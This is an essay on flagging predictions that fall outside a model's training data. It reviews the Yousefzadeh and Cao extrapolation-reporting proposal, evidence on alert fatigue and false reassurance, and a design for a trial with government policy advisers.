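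A warning can also do harm if people already rely too little on a good model. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that presenting a model as more confident than it is can improve joint human-AI accuracy. This depends on the model deserving more trust than it gets, which is a risky assumption far from the training data.

The format of a warning also matters. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) converts distance from the training data into a "confidence score" for users of diagnostic software. Users could easily mistake this score for the probability that the diagnosis is right.

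### The proposal that models report extrapolation

Yousefzadeh and Cao want the law to require this kind of warning. Under their proposal, a model would check whether each new case falls within the convex hull of its training data. If it didn't, the model would report that the case was outside, which variables were involved and the size of the gap in each. Cases with "statistically excessive" extrapolation would go to a human expert. In a hospital, the physician might also see the most similar past patients, but the patient would learn only which variables were unusual, to protect other people's privacy.

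In *Clueless AI*, Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022) drafted a clause for Article 13 of the EU's AI Act that would attach this information to every decision an AI system makes. Article 13 itself doesn't require a warning for each prediction. Cao and Yousefzadeh compare the idea to a nurse referring an unfamiliar case to a physician.

Their example shows that the content of the report depends partly on which variables the calculation can change. A 55-year-old unmarried manager from Thailand lies outside the hull of a census dataset. If the calculation can change her type of work, the closest point is a 26-year-old Thai woman in a clerical job. If it can also change her country of origin, the closest point is a blend of two unmarried Vietnamese people with an average age of 26. If the country is left completely open, the closest point is a group of single white women of about her age. The first two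 reports would make her age look like the main problem, but her age wouldn't appear in the third. An agency would have to decide in advance which variables can change.

Yousefzadeh and Cao support the proposal with geometry and case studies, and didn't test whether such reports improve anyone's decisions.

### If most cases carry a flag

In two of Yousefzadeh and Cao's three datasets, more than half of the test cases would get a flag. The share could be higher for policy questions. When King and Zeng switched countries between full democracy and autocracy, 72 percent of the hypothetical cases fell outside the hull.

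Suppose an office receives 100 forecasts, and 10 are badly wrong, all of them outside the hull. If 54 forecasts are flagged, more than four out of five flags are false alarms, and busy officials will probably stop reading them. A stricter rule that flagged 15 forecasts, including 9 of the bad ones, would miss one bad forecast, but most of its flags would be correct.

Sending only excessive extrapolation to an expert is a partial solution, but Yousefzadeh and Cao don't say how much extrapolation is excessive. In the census data, flagging only the people who matched no training record on categories such as sex and marital status would cut the share flagged from 52 to 7 percent. These figures don't show whether those are the cases the model gets wrong.

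Reporting the size of the gap might also keep people's attention, but readers who ignored the width of a range may ignore this number too. Simpler signals may work better. In a randomised experiment by Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions with coarse AI risk categories, divided at a threshold derived from theory, than with a continuous risk score or no AI help. The categories described a borrower's risk, not distance from the training data, so the result supports a flag only indirectly.

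These experiments don't settle whether people would ignore frequent flags. The typical participant in Liu and colleagues' study finished in under ten minutes, and people would presumably take weeks to tire of warnings.

### If a missing flag looks like approval

The second objection has better evidence. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. An official could similarly put less effort into checking a forecast without a flag, since a system that flags some forecasts seems to have checked the rest.

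DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested endorsements that openly expressed approval, and these improved decisions. But the familiar cases in that experiment did need smaller corrections. In policy, a proposal can be close to the data on every recorded variable and still have a bad forecast, as happened with the shipping models. An endorsement would then discourage the scrutiny that might catch the error.

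A more careful message might help, such as "This levy is within the range of past levies. The check doesn't cover how people will respond to a permanent one." Users could also be told how a system performs on particular groups of cases, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes. An untried policy has no such record, so the description could only cover the most similar policies that have been tried.

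Agarwal and Moehring prefer to go beyond a flag and let the AI decide the cases where it is confident. People decide the uncertain cases and still see the AI's prediction. They found that showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work this way. This is a sensible way to check thousands of factual claims, provided that the AI's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Far from the training data, confidence often stays high when accuracy falls. Few governments would also let a model adopt a tax on its own.

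### A trial with officials

There is very little evidence about the people in government who would receive these warnings. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 16 studies with online workers in its participant table. Hoong's loan specialists are the participants most similar to officials in the experiments covered here. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a field experiment with management consultants on tasks inside and outside an AI system's abilities, but a task can be beyond a system's abilities without being far from its training data. None of these studies had officials judge a forecast for an untried policy.

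Existing experiments can show that a type of message changes behaviour and that people make certain mistakes without it. They can't measure how much the message would affect a treasury official who has worked on a tax for years, can ask the modeller questions and has a minister waiting for a number.

A useful trial would recruit budget analysts and policy advisers and give each a series of proposals from a simulated country, where the researchers know the true effect of every policy. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to see a range, a statement about the evidence, both or neither, and to see flags on either a tenth of the proposals or more than half. They should spread the proposals over several weeks, so that participants have time to grow tired of the flags.

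Experiments should include some proposals near the training data with inaccurate forecasts, to test whether advisers become careless when they see no warning. They should also include some proposals far from the data with accurate forecasts. Otherwise, a warning that made advisers reject everything new would look like a success. Advisers should be able to recommend a small pilot, which is often the best response to a forecast that nobody can check.

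The main outcome should be how much worse each recommendation is than the best one available, not how much the adviser trusts the forecast. A second measure, weight of advice, would show how far the forecast moved the adviser:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (forecast − first estimate)

Suppose an adviser first expects a waste index of 60, sees a forecast of 0 and settles on 45. The adviser has given the forecast a weight of 0.25. A good warning would lower this weight for bad forecasts without lowering it much for good ones.

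A trial comparing advisers who saw the statement about evidence with advisers who didn't would need about 350 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3 standard deviation improvement in recommendations. If the improvement were half that size, the trial would need about 1,400 advisers. Few governments could spare that many, so the trial would probably have to run in several countries or as part of existing training courses.
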